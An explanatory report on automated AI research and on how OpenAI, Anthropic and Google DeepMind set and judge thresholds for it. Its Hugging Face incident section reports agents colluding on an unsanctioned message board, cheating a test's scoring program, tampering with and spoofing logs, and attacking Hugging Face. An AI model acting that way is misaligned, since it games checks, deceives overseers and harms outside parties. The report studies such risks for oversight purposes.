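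The group's advantage was clearer once the easy improvements had been made. Gao and colleagues started both systems from the group's script, which scored 0.9777, with the same list of dead ends. The single agent found no improvement in 100 experiments. The group accepted seven changes in 93 experiments and reached 0.9730. One of the seven only corrected the measured score of the starting script, but the total gain is more than six times the usual variation between seeds. The single agent never proposed the group's first discovery, a change in the order of operations inside the model, so the group's advantage here was not only speed.

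The group may have done so partly by thinking more, since it used more tokens for the same number of experiments. Gao and colleagues also ran this comparison only once. They ran a similar comparison on a model that predicts how mutations affect a protein. Over three runs each, the group averaged 0.838 and the single agent 0.809 (higher is better), and every group run beat every single-agent run. The group again used a kind of change that the single agent never found.

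How the agents shared their work mattered. With a similar number of experiments on Karpathy's task, nine agents that shared nothing reached only 0.9833, worse than a single agent. Nine agents that shared everything but had to stay in teams chosen in advance did no better.

Gao and colleagues also varied the size of the group. Most of these scores come from single runs, so small differences between them may be due to chance.

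| Agents | Training a language model (lower is better) | Predicting a drug side effect (higher is better) | Predicting protein binding from scratch (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.9777 | 0.780 | 0.874 |
| 4 | 0.9778 | 0.803 | 0.835 |
| 9 | 0.9777 | 0.867 | 0.670 |
| 14 | 0.9821 | 0.843 | 0.506 |

For training a language model, one analyst and one experimenter did as well as a group of nine. Gao and colleagues estimate that nine agents working fully in parallel would finish sooner, in about 8 rounds compared with 26 for two. In practice, the number of chips also limits speed. Using four chips instead of one cut the average time per experiment from 9.7 minutes to 4.4, which is only 2.2 times faster, because the agents' thinking took as long as before.

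The choice of model may matter as much as the number of agents. When Gao and colleagues replaced Claude with OpenAI's Codex agent, the group reached 0.9765 within 19 experiments and did not improve on it in the next 81. This was only one run, but it shows that a group can also get stuck.

### The Hugging Face incident

The experiments so far used at most 14 agents, which researchers had set up to work together. In the July 2026 incident at Hugging Face, about 1,200 OpenAI agents coordinated without permission during a hacking test called ExploitGym. The main outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). To prepare it, two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI. Unlike METR's assessment of Anthropic, it says that OpenAI's redactions removed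 nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted.

Between 7 and 13 July, the supposedly isolated agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files, about 58 per agent, on an unsanctioned message board. Greenblatt (2026) reports in the summary of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that within four hours they had developed a way to cheat on the whole test. They then spent days working together to make the scoring program accept the cheat, and tried to tamper with logs. About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the scoring program worked.

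A message board makes coordination on this scale much easier, because an agent can post a discovery once for all the others to read. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has a 0.5% chance of finding a cheat when working alone. About six of them will find one, and the other agents won't benefit unless the cheat is shared. The chance that at least one agent finds a cheat is 99.8%, and once it is posted, all 1,200 can use it. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, agents had to fit their conversations into a small fixed budget.

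The agents coordinated by building on each other's discoveries, and the group got better at cheating on one test. This wasn't self-improvement, because they were working to defeat a scoring program rather than to build a more capable model. A company could therefore have an incident like this without being any closer to automating AI research.

noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed, so the agents' own records aren't a reliable guide to which agent did what. But even if a single agent could eventually have carried out the same attack, speed is itself dangerous. In four hours, 1,200 agents can do up to 4,800 hours of work. One agent working around the clock would need 200 days, which would give people far longer to notice and stop it.

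## How the threshold is written into company and public rules

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each set a threshold for automated AI R&D, but their definitions differ so much that the same work could put one company over its threshold and leave another well below. The thresholds appear in frontier safety policies, where developers state which abilities could make a model dangerous and what they will do when a model has them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with such policies.

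Companies measure automated AI R&D in three main ways. They compare AI with a human worker, ask whether it could replace researchers entirely, or measure how much faster AI progress has become.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level if it has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024.

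A Critical model can improve itself recursively, which OpenAI treats as the same thing as fully automated AI R&D. Either of two signs is enough:

- The leading indicator is a research-scientist agent that is superhuman.
- The lagging indicator is a model that brings about a generation's worth of improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. It has to keep up this pace for several months.

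OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of the faster pace, which implies that the same progress took about 20 weeks in 2024. If development ran at five times the 2024 pace for six months before the lagging indicator applied, it would produce two and a half years' worth of progress at the old pace. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* estimates about three years.

The indicators also don't quite match the description. Suppose agents take over all of a company's AI research and are exactly as good as the people they replace, but a shortage of chips keeps progress at its old speed. AI R&D is then fully automated, but neither indicator, read literally, applies, because the agents aren't superhuman and progress hasn't become five times faster.

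Until April 2025, OpenAI grouped self-improvement with other abilities under "model autonomy". It made self-improvement a separate category because a rapid acceleration in AI capabilities would be hard to track and perhaps impossible to undo, and because self-improvement requires different tests. The other abilities include a model's ability to act for long periods without direction, and its ability to copy itself while resisting shutdown. OpenAI now studies these other abilities as research categories and does not define High or Critical levels for them.

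These definitions come from version 2 of the framework, and a later version may change them. In August 2026, OpenAI said it would rewrite its safety rules. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published that month, explains that the need for better safeguards during training had become more urgent because of the Hugging Face incident and early signs that its Astra model might be Critical for cybersecurity.

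### Anthropic's changing definition

Anthropic has rewritten its threshold several times. Its first policy, in September 2023, had a threshold for AI that could copy itself and adapt, but none for AI research. Anthropic added one in October 2024, for systems that could significantly advance AI development, and split it into two levels in March 2025. A model would reach the lower level, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate entry-level AI research, and the higher level if it could dramatically accelerate "effective scaling", which combines growth in computing power with improvements in algorithms.

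If a model crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, Anthropic had to identify the most immediate dangers from the model pursuing its own goals and explain how it had reduced them. From the first version of its policy, Anthropic had also promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI.

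Version 3, in February 2026, was a complete rewrite. Its latest revision, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July. The threshold now applies to AI that can fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams, in fields where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power. These fields include energy, robotics and weapons, but for now Anthropic evaluates only AI R&D. It considers the threshold crossed if either of two conditions holds:

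- Substitution: its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers, at no more than five times the cost.
- "Dramatic acceleration": AI progress has doubled, or Anthropic expects it to, and automation is a plausible cause of much of the doubling. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

The new rate has to be twice the rate that Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and also twice the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.

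Doubling means making two years' normal progress in one year. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold a year, effective scaling is normally $3 \times 3 = 9$-fold a year. Two such years give $9 \times 9 = 81$-fold scaling, so doubled progress means 81-fold scaling in one year, not 18-fold.

The original version 3 of Anthropic's policy described AI compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one year. Some readers thought this might mean doubling researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it meant progress in AI's overall abilities, which may rise by much less than productivity.

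The July revision covers the case of a company that gets a lot of help from AI but isn't speeding up. Suppose AI doubles the pace of progress while slower growth in chips halves it, leaving the pace unchanged. Anthropic wouldn't count this as crossing the threshold, because the steady trend might continue. That fits its stated aim of detecting the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, a point it says has been difficult to define. But the company's pace would double as soon as its chip supply recovered, without any earlier warning from the threshold.

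Anthropic's policy has no early-warning level for AI R&D, although the company says in it that an earlier or more easily measured threshold may be sensible. METR thought Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold, but that threshold isn't part of this policy. The closest the policy comes to an earlier trigger is a rule that Anthropic's regular risk reports must cover any internal model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research, even if the model hasn't crossed the AI R&D threshold.

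### Google DeepMind's acceleration and automation levels

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), last updated in April, distinguishes accelerating AI development from automating it. A model reaches the acceleration level when people have used it to speed up AI development and progress has become substantially faster than it was historically, though Google doesn't put a number on "substantially".

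A model reaches the automation level when it can do all the work of "any team of researchers at Google focused on improving AI capabilities" at roughly the same total cost. "Any team" could mean at least one team or every team. If Google had 20 such teams and the model could replace only one, it would reach the level on the first reading but not the second.

The acceleration level is a lagging measure, because the speed-up must already have happened. Google therefore also sets alert thresholds slightly below its critical levels, to warn that a model may reach one before the next full assessment. For AI research, Google can use records of its own progress as well as tests, since it doesn't expect outsiders to put much more effort into this research than it does. In *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Mathur, 2026), the company's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu,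 credits self-improvement with the recent leap in its models' abilities. His statement is relevant to the acceleration level, but he doesn't give a rate, so it can't establish whether Google has reached that level.

### Expert proposals and public rules

The 2024 statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, issued in Beijing, bases its threshold on whether an improvement has human approval and assistance, regardless of its speed. This rule is easy to state, but "approval" could mean a careful review or one person accepting a thousand changes a day.

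Clymer and colleagues' first threshold compares AI agents with half of a company's research staff, and their second combines speed with independence from people. A regulator that wanted to set its own threshold would also have to answer Krystal Jackson's question of what separates recursive self-improvement from routine AI development.

Public rules mostly let companies set the threshold. GovAI writes that company policies have served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. It defines catastrophic risk by certain kinds of incident, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control, and automated AI R&D isn't one of them. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists the ability to automate AI R&D among the capabilities developers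 should consider when identifying serious risks, but it doesn't set a threshold for that ability.

A company could therefore comply with either set of rules and still choose its own measure. METR (2025) has published a sample framework based mainly on the EU code and partly on SB 53, with placeholders for companies to fill in.

### One laboratory, different verdicts

Suppose a laboratory's models now gain 26 points a year on a capability index. They gained 10 in 2024 and 12 a year in the laboratory's best long period before AI contributed much. Without AI, the laboratory would expect 13 this year, so AI has doubled its rate of progress. Progress is still accelerating. Agents write nearly all the code and run the experiments. People approve the results. They also choose the research questions, because the agents choose badly.

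| Definition | What it measures | Has the laboratory reached it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Equivalence to a human worker | Almost certainly |
| OpenAI, Critical (leading indicator) | Superiority to a human worker | No |
| OpenAI, Critical (lagging indicator) | Acceleration | No |
| Anthropic, AI R&D-4 (before version 3) | Equivalence to a human worker | Probably |
| Anthropic, substitution | Full automation | No |
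| Anthropic, dramatic acceleration | Acceleration | Yes |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration level | Acceleration | Probably |
| Google DeepMind, automation level | Full automation | No |
| Clymer and colleagues, first threshold | Equivalence to human workers | Probably |
| Clymer and colleagues, second threshold | Acceleration with little human help | No |
| Beijing statement | Human approval and assistance | No |

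The three acceleration tests set different thresholds because they use different multiples and baselines. If a generation of models is a fixed number of index points, OpenAI's lagging indicator requires 50 points a year, five times the 2024 rate. Anthropic's test requires 26 points a year, twice the higher of two baseline rates, 12 and 13. Google's requires a rate above the historical one, by an unstated amount.

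Anthropic's verdict also depends on a forecast. If the laboratory's speed had levelled off at 26 points a year, its trend would no longer point to greater acceleration, and Anthropic would probably conclude that the threshold had not been met.

AI R&D-4 is easier to reach than substitution because entry-level researchers usually work on questions that someone else has chosen. Clymer and colleagues' first threshold compares losing the agents with losing half the researchers. Losing the agents would halve progress, from 26 points a year to 13. Losing half the researchers would probably reduce it by less, because each remaining researcher would have more chips.

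The fully automated company with a shortage of chips would get almost the opposite results. If its agents were cheap enough, it would satisfy Anthropic's substitution condition and reach Google's automation level, but it would meet none of the acceleration tests. Agents that cost three times as much as the researchers they replaced would be within Anthropic's cost limit but probably not Google's.

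The comparisons with human workers seem most useful for early warning, because AI can match an assistant or a junior researcher long before it can replace a whole staff. They are also hard to verify, because someone has to estimate how much an extra engineer would have helped each researcher in 2024.

### What a crossing requires

The definitions also have very different consequences. When a model reaches High in self-improvement, OpenAI requires stronger security for it. For a model at High in cybersecurity, OpenAI requires more, including safeguards against misaligned behaviour before large-scale internal use. It separately calls for a report on misalignment safeguards when a model reaches High in any category. OpenAI also says the company should have made significant progress on the safety and security work required at Critical by the time a model reaches High in self-improvement.

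At the Critical threshold, OpenAI halts further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. It must then apply safeguards during development as well as before release. OpenAI may relax its requirements if it confirms that a competitor has released an equally dangerous system without comparable protection. It would have to announce the change, judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the risk, and still protect its own model better than the competitor did.

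Under Anthropic's policy, crossing the threshold doesn't automatically stop anything. The company plans to keep logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for security threats, suspicious behaviour by staff or models, and training data that conflicts with its goals for Claude. It also plans ambitious security projects, systematic alignment tests and public risk reports that at least one outside expert reviews.

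Anthropic recommends a much stricter standard for the industry as a whole. A developer should make a strong argument that neither a team backed by a leading state nor any insider, including the chief executive, could use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe, and that the model is unlikely to cause one by itself. Anthropic doesn't promise to meet this standard alone. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

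Anthropic promises to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a model at this level, and that delay lasts only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor at this level has strong safety measures and its own are worse. Both promises depend on information about other companies, which Anthropic admits it will often lack.

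When a model reaches either of Google DeepMind's threshold levels, the company requires a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The company must approve the safety case before it releases the model or uses it internally for high-risk work such as automating AI research. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) explains that the company included large internal deployments because these models will probably become part of how it develops AI. But the company can continue developing a model without a safety case.

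Google also uses a RAND scale to recommend how well the field should protect such a model's weights. It recommends level 3 for acceleration, with measures that stop anyone from getting access alone, and level 4 for automation, with more isolation for the weights and better data-centre security. Google can accept a lower level if it judges that adequate, for example because similar models elsewhere are no better protected.

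The laboratory that doubled its speed would therefore need better security under OpenAI's rules, an externally reviewed risk report under Anthropic's, and probably a safety case under Google's. None of the three companies' rules would automatically make it stop. OpenAI's automatic halt applies only to a superhuman research agent or a fivefold speed-up, which are among the hardest thresholds to reach.

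### Where coordinated agents fit

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have no threshold for coordinated agents. The other nine developers on METR's list may treat coordination differently.

The companies' thresholds for AI research still cover some coordination. A doubling in the pace of progress would count under Anthropic's acceleration test whether it came from 10,000 agents working together or from one better model. Replacing a whole research staff would presumably take many agents too, so the substitution condition implicitly includes coordination. OpenAI's leading indicator describes a single superhuman agent, so a group of ordinary agents that together outperformed any human scientist might not count, at least until progress became five times faster.

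Google comes closest to addressing the issue. It expects acceleration to come from "systems of models integrated with workflows" rather than a model alone. It gives this as a reason for less demanding security at the acceleration level, since a thief who took only the weights would get only part of the system. That reasoning makes sense for theft, but it also means that testing the model alone would miss part of the ability. Google tries to test models with the extra software and computing power that a real system would have.

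The timing of the tests also matters, because a company can get more research out of the same model by reorganising its agents. Google does a full assessment before it first releases a new model and again if a later version is much more capable. Reorganising the agents doesn't create a new version, so it might not trigger an assessment, although Google could still notice the change in its records of its own progress. OpenAI and Anthropic have rules that give them a better chance of noticing the gain. OpenAI's framework covers any agentic system that substantially advances what AI can do, including important ones that it uses only internally. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, whether or not it has released a model.

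Groups of agents that do something other than AI research fall under different categories, or under none. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to defeat a scoring program, so their abilities would fall under OpenAI's cybersecurity category, not self-improvement. OpenAI mentions collusion between a model and the AI systems that oversee it only as an example in a research category, for which it has set no High or Critical level.

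## How a crossing of the threshold is judged

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met its own threshold for automated AI R&D. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic had said in its August risk report that it didn't believe its models had reached it. In the three months between, Anthropic and METR reached several different verdicts, partly because they used different measures and partly because the threshold is hard to apply.

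### Anthropic's verdicts from August to November

The disputed condition, "dramatic acceleration", requires the pace of progress to double, with AI a plausible cause of much of the increase. Anthropic published its risk report on 14 August, covering the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the company believed AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Anthropic rated the risk from automated R&D "low".

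Anthropic was less sure in a private version of the report. Brinsa writes that the company's central estimate was just below 2, and that it thought this more likely to be too high than too low but still called a figure above 2 plausible. METR read both versions and calculated that one of the private report's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's judgement that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

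METR thought Anthropic might already have crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not (Zinner, 2026). Zinner's newsletter article, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, follows the decision through Anthropic's filings. Zinner takes the threshold to be the doubling condition in Anthropic's policy, not a separate early-warning level, and METR's comparison with a factor of 2 supports this reading.

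| Date in 2026 | Document | Estimate or verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Public risk report | Less than 2 |
| August | Private risk report | Just below 2, possibly above |
| September | Claude Opus 5.5 system card | At least 1.5 |
| Before 5 November | Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | About 1.7 |
| 2 November | Amended prospectus | "May imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR's assessment | About 1.9 |
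| 9 November | Claude Mythos 5.2 system card | This model has not met it, though that is uncertain |
| 10 November | Second amended prospectus | Met, judging by expected progress |

The speed-up figures come from different measures, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that the last two estimates also come from different sets of models. The figures therefore don't show the speed-up falling in September and then recovering.

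Anthropic announced its decision in the prospectus for its stock market listing. In the first version, on 26 October, it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later it added that this had already happened once. On 10 November it wrote that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. It also removed a sentence saying that it hadn't designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

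The Mythos 5.2 card, dated a day earlier, doesn't contradict this, because it covers one model and the filing is about the direction of the whole company. A threshold based on pace applies to a research organisation, so no test of a single model can show that the organisation has crossed it.

In his statement in ETV Bharat, McCandlish said the analysis he promised on 5 November would also cover where Anthropic stood against its policy. It hadn't appeared by 12 November, when Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. In the filing, Anthropic promises further reports and says it is still assessing the data and working out what meeting the threshold implies.

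### Why the data couldn't settle the question

Four days before the filing, Cotra argued that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She compared the policy's wording with METR's finding that progress had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI. Her conclusion matched Anthropic's, but METR's figures support it less firmly than they seem to.

METR's benchmark estimate is 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is roughly a 40% chance that the true ratio is above 2. This probability doesn't account for doubts about the index itself. More benchmark scores would narrow the range, but distinguishing 1.9 from 2 would require a great many.

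Anthropic also has to reach twice the higher of its policy's two baselines, one of which is the pace it would expect today without much help from AI. If the pace has gone from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, as METR estimates, that baseline is 1.2, and 2 is only 1.67 times that. With the same 80% share, the pace $r$ has to satisfy

$$r \ge 2\,[1 + 0.2\,(r-1)]$$

which means that $r$ must be at least 2.67. METR wouldn't be surprised by a true figure as high as 3, so Anthropic may have reached this level, but METR's central estimates fall short of it.

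Anthropic's policy counts a doubling that the company expects as well as one that it observes. A good argument for counting both is that benchmark scores reflect research done months earlier, so a company that waits for a clear trend will introduce its safeguards late. Anthropic admits in the filing that much of its evidence comes from lagging indicators.

But outsiders can't check Anthropic's forecast, because Anthropic redacted METR's discussion of forecasts for future models and didn't state in the filing which models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when. Anyone who accepts the decision has to trust Anthropic's forecasters, though in this case they reached the verdict that puts more demands on the company.

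### What each instrument can measure

Anthropic and METR used several kinds of evidence, each of which can mislead in a different way. The last column of the table covers coordination. A company's research can speed up because its model is better or because its agents are better organised, and these two causes require different tests and safeguards.

| Instrument | What it measures | Main weakness | Can it separate a better model from better-organised agents? |
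|---|---|---|---|
| Task benchmarks | Success on fixed tasks | Models outgrow the tasks | Yes, if testers change one at a time |
| Capability index | How fast scores rise from model to model | Depends on the baseline and arrives late | No |
| Staff surveys | How much people think AI helps them | Guesswork about individuals | No |
| Code counts | Volume of output | More code isn't more research | No |
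| Uplift experiments | The same work with and without AI | Slow, expensive and narrow | Yes, if researchers assign the arrangement at random |
| Expert interviews | How people do the research and what has changed | Few people, all from one company | Partly |

A capability index gives a number that looks precise but depends on many choices. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable methods. When METR included models from every developer, it got 1.4. METR offers two explanations for the gap. The index may have understated the ability of Anthropic's earlier models, in which case some of the acceleration isn't real, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

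An index also doesn't show how a company organised the research. A better way to train models raises the next model's score by the same amount whether better-organised agents or a single brilliant agent discovered it.

Surveys are quick, and staff know things about their own work that no test covers. In Slack polls, Anthropic's staff reported a 12-fold gain in productivity. But METR treats these polls as very weak evidence, partly because people answered with little effort.

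Cotra thinks the figure fits a doubling of the pace of progress surprisingly well. She reasons backwards from the doubling. Algorithms are only one source of progress, alongside the computing power used for training, so they would have to improve perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. Better algorithms in turn depend on both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour would have to become 4 to 9 times as productive, the square of 2 to 3. She raises this to about 10 because a company that moves faster also uses up its easy improvements faster.

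The same survey answer can put Anthropic above or below a twofold threshold, depending on how much labour matters to algorithmic research. Suppose that training compute and algorithms contribute equally to progress, that the growth of computing power hasn't changed, and that ideas don't get harder to find. If labour accounts for half of algorithmic research, a 12-fold gain makes algorithms improve $\sqrt{12} \approx 3.5$ times as fast and overall progress about 2.2 times as fast. If labour accounts for a third, algorithms improve $\sqrt[3]{12} \approx 2.3$ times as fast and overall progress is about 1.6 times as fast.

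Counts of code have the same difficulty. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output. But he assumed that a line of code is worth as much as before, and other people at METR disagree with his modelling. If agents write twice as many lines to do the same job, eight times as much code represents only four times as much work.

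An uplift experiment can do better because it includes a comparison group. Researchers decide at random which tasks people may do with AI and compare the results, which rules out the explanation that people used AI on easier work. But the findings can be narrow. Shen and Tamkin's participants, for example, were learning an unfamiliar programming library, a very different situation from that of experienced staff working with hundreds of agents.

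Experiments in which some researchers work without AI also delay research more as AI gets more useful. If AI makes someone 12 times as fast, a task that takes a day with AI takes 12 days without it. A company that thinks it is in a race won't want many of its researchers in the group without AI.

Interviews can explain a change that the other methods only detect. For example, an engineer can say that a new model made no difference but that a new way of dividing work between agents saved a week. METR's interviews at Anthropic covered topics agreed beforehand, which excluded particularly sensitive ones. METR worked most closely with two employees whom it considers the company's best informed on measuring acceleration. They were probably the right people to ask, but this meant METR partly relied on the people whose measurements it was checking.

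### Separating the model from the organisation

A company could check whether its model or its organisation had improved by testing the old and new models under both the old and new organisation, with the same research tasks and budget. The success rates below are illustrative.

| | Old way of organising agents | New way of organising agents |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40% | 48% |
| New model | 50% | 65% |

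The new model alone adds 10 percentage points, and the new organisation alone adds 8. Together they add 25, so 7 points come only from combining them. Perhaps the new model is better at coordinating agents than the old one was. A company that tested the new model only with the old organisation would report a gain of 10 points and miss the other 15.

This only works if the tasks are hard enough. Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated R&D had saturated by August, and all four combinations might score close to 100% on a saturated test. Replacing those tests would require longer and more open-ended projects, which cost more to run and are harder to score.

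### OpenAI's fivefold indicator

Critics say OpenAI's Critical level would be triggered too late, because its lagging indicator requires a fivefold speed-up to last several months, by which time about three years' worth of progress would have occurred.

The figure is slightly high for the case they describe, in which the pace suddenly jumps to fivefold and stays there for six months, producing two and a half years' worth of progress. But a sudden jump is unlikely. If the pace rose steadily from 1 to 5 over the six months beforehand, it would average 3 and add another year and a half, for a total of four years. If OpenAI took "several months" to mean three, the total with the same six-month rise would be two years and nine months.

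OpenAI could argue that it needs a sustained speed-up to avoid false alarms. A single model can arrive early because a training run went well, and halting development over one such release would be a mistake. OpenAI also has a lower level, High, but that level requires only stronger security. The superhuman research agent in its leading indicator could trigger a halt before any fivefold speed-up, though OpenAI hasn't said how it would test whether an agent is superhuman at research.

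Measuring a fivefold speed-up is also difficult. Epoch AI estimates that the efficiency of pre-training algorithms doubles every 4.5 to 14.3 months, a threefold range of uncertainty. If an evaluator had equally uncertain estimates for two separate periods and found a fivefold speed-up between them, the true speed-up could be anywhere from about 2 to 11 times. The evaluator could conclude that progress had sped up, but not that it had sped up at least fivefold.

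The critics would instead have companies halt when an AI system succeeds half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two months. This rule is clearer, and an independent body could apply it, but the testing would be expensive. Measuring how long people take on 30 such tasks, with one person doing each, would require five years of skilled work.

### Companies that judge themselves

Anthropic decided for itself that it had met its threshold, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind would also decide for themselves. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 describes outside organisations helping to test biological and cyber risks, but none evaluating self-improvement.

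The usual worry is that a company will avoid a verdict that costs it money, but Anthropic also had reasons to declare a crossing. It was preparing to sell shares, and a claim that AI is doubling the speed of its research might attract investors as well as alarm them. It could also face legal action if its prospectus misled investors. Because its judgment could have been biased in either direction, the fact that it eventually declared a crossing doesn't show that self-certification works.

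METR's reviews are better evidence of what outsiders add. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February report, it found that the company hadn't adequately supported its conclusion that the risk from automated R&D was very low. In the August report, it found the gap between the public and private wording. Without METR, readers would have seen only the public wording, "less than two". METR could criticise the reports, but it couldn't change the verdict or publish the evidence that Anthropic redacted.

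If McCandlish is right that the redacted evidence would help other developers go faster, publishing everything would be a mistake, but a company can still share evidence privately. thezvi supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic so that legislators could read the full assessment. A regulator with technical staff could judge it better and keep the details confidential.

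### Doubts about any precise line

Some researchers think the threshold is in the wrong place, so better evidence wouldn't be enough. Bodkin and colleagues quote one of the 25 researchers whom Field, Douglas and Krueger surveyed, who said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the intelligence explosion people fear.

A regulator could set a limit of 90% on the share of code that AI writes, which is easy to count. But a company could pass 90% while people still made every important decision and progress was no faster than before. It could also stay below 90% by having people retype some of the code. "Runaway self-improvement" is much closer to what the researchers worry about, but nobody could say exactly when it had begun.

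A survey of 25 people can't show how common this doubt is. Even if they were a random sample of AI researchers, the 14 who ranked automated AI R&D as a serious or primary risk could represent anything from about 37% to 75% of the field. The argument is sound however common the doubt is, but it applies to most safety rules. Drivers can be dangerous below the speed limit, but the limit works because police can check it and because driving faster is usually more dangerous. Regulators could also use several measures to make it harder for a company to avoid them all.

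### Proposed remedies

Anthropic has promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. McCandlish says this promise is separate from METR's assessment, which he sees as an example of why evaluators are useful. METR's assessment took about two and a half people 11 weeks. Evaluators who stayed all year could see forecasts when staff made them, compare them with later results, and notice when the company reorganised its agents between models. Bodkin and colleagues cite a scale of audit quality by Brundage and others, on which every level above the lowest requires at least months of deep access. Even with such access, redaction remains a problem if the company can still decide what the evaluators may publish.

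Reporting duties would let outsiders follow the same measures over time. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* describes the kind of data Anthropic wants other companies to publish too. In August, Anthropic's research and engineering agents made more than a billion decisions, and an automatic monitor blocked about one in 47,000. A second system reviewed the agents' records afterwards, and people looked at about 50 high-priority cases a week. But a company could reduce the number of blocked decisions by making its monitor less strict. Anthropic acknowledges that the industry has no standard methods and that using AI to judge AI's work is risky. A reporting duty would therefore have to set standard definitions, and someone would still have to decide which values are too high. Bodkin and colleagues point out that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has named a value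 at which its published measures would trigger limits.

Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits that stop work when the team responsible can't explain it. The team must understand the design thoroughly and know the findings well. It doesn't have to explain why the model behaves as it does, since nobody in the industry fully can. No single person has to know everything, but someone on the team must understand each key part. If a team keeps failing, it loses the right to release its work and has to withdraw releases that depend on that work.

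Auditors wouldn't have to check everything. If 5% of a company's contributions were ones that nobody understood, auditing 20 contributions at random would have a 64% chance of finding at least one of them, and auditing 60 would have a 95% chance. Audits address the loss of human understanding, which can become dangerous at any speed. They wouldn't show whether progress had doubled, and a team could understand every step of a process that was accelerating out of control. Audits would also slow research down, and a company that fears its competitors may not accept that unless they have to be audited too.

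In an essay published on 30 November, Amodei said that Anthropic had already delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The company now waits 14 days before using any new model that advances the frontier for research on later models, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend.

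In Burtsev's model, a waiting period lengthens the delay before an improvement feeds back into research, but it doesn't change $R_{AI}$. With an $R_{AI}$ of 1.2 and a half-year cycle, extra ability can grow by at most 44% a year. Adding 14 days to each cycle lowers this to about 40%, and adding 90 days lowers it to about 28%. The wait slows growth and gives people time to study each model before it helps build the next, but it can't stop a self-amplifying process.

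Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei's plan depends on a regulator whose conduct nobody would check. He also thinks the plan would let the leading laboratories write the rules that apply to them and shut out competitors. His first objection applies most strongly to the power to extend the wait. The basic wait requires less judgement than Anthropic's threshold, because it would start with each new frontier model and nobody would first have to decide whether progress had doubled.
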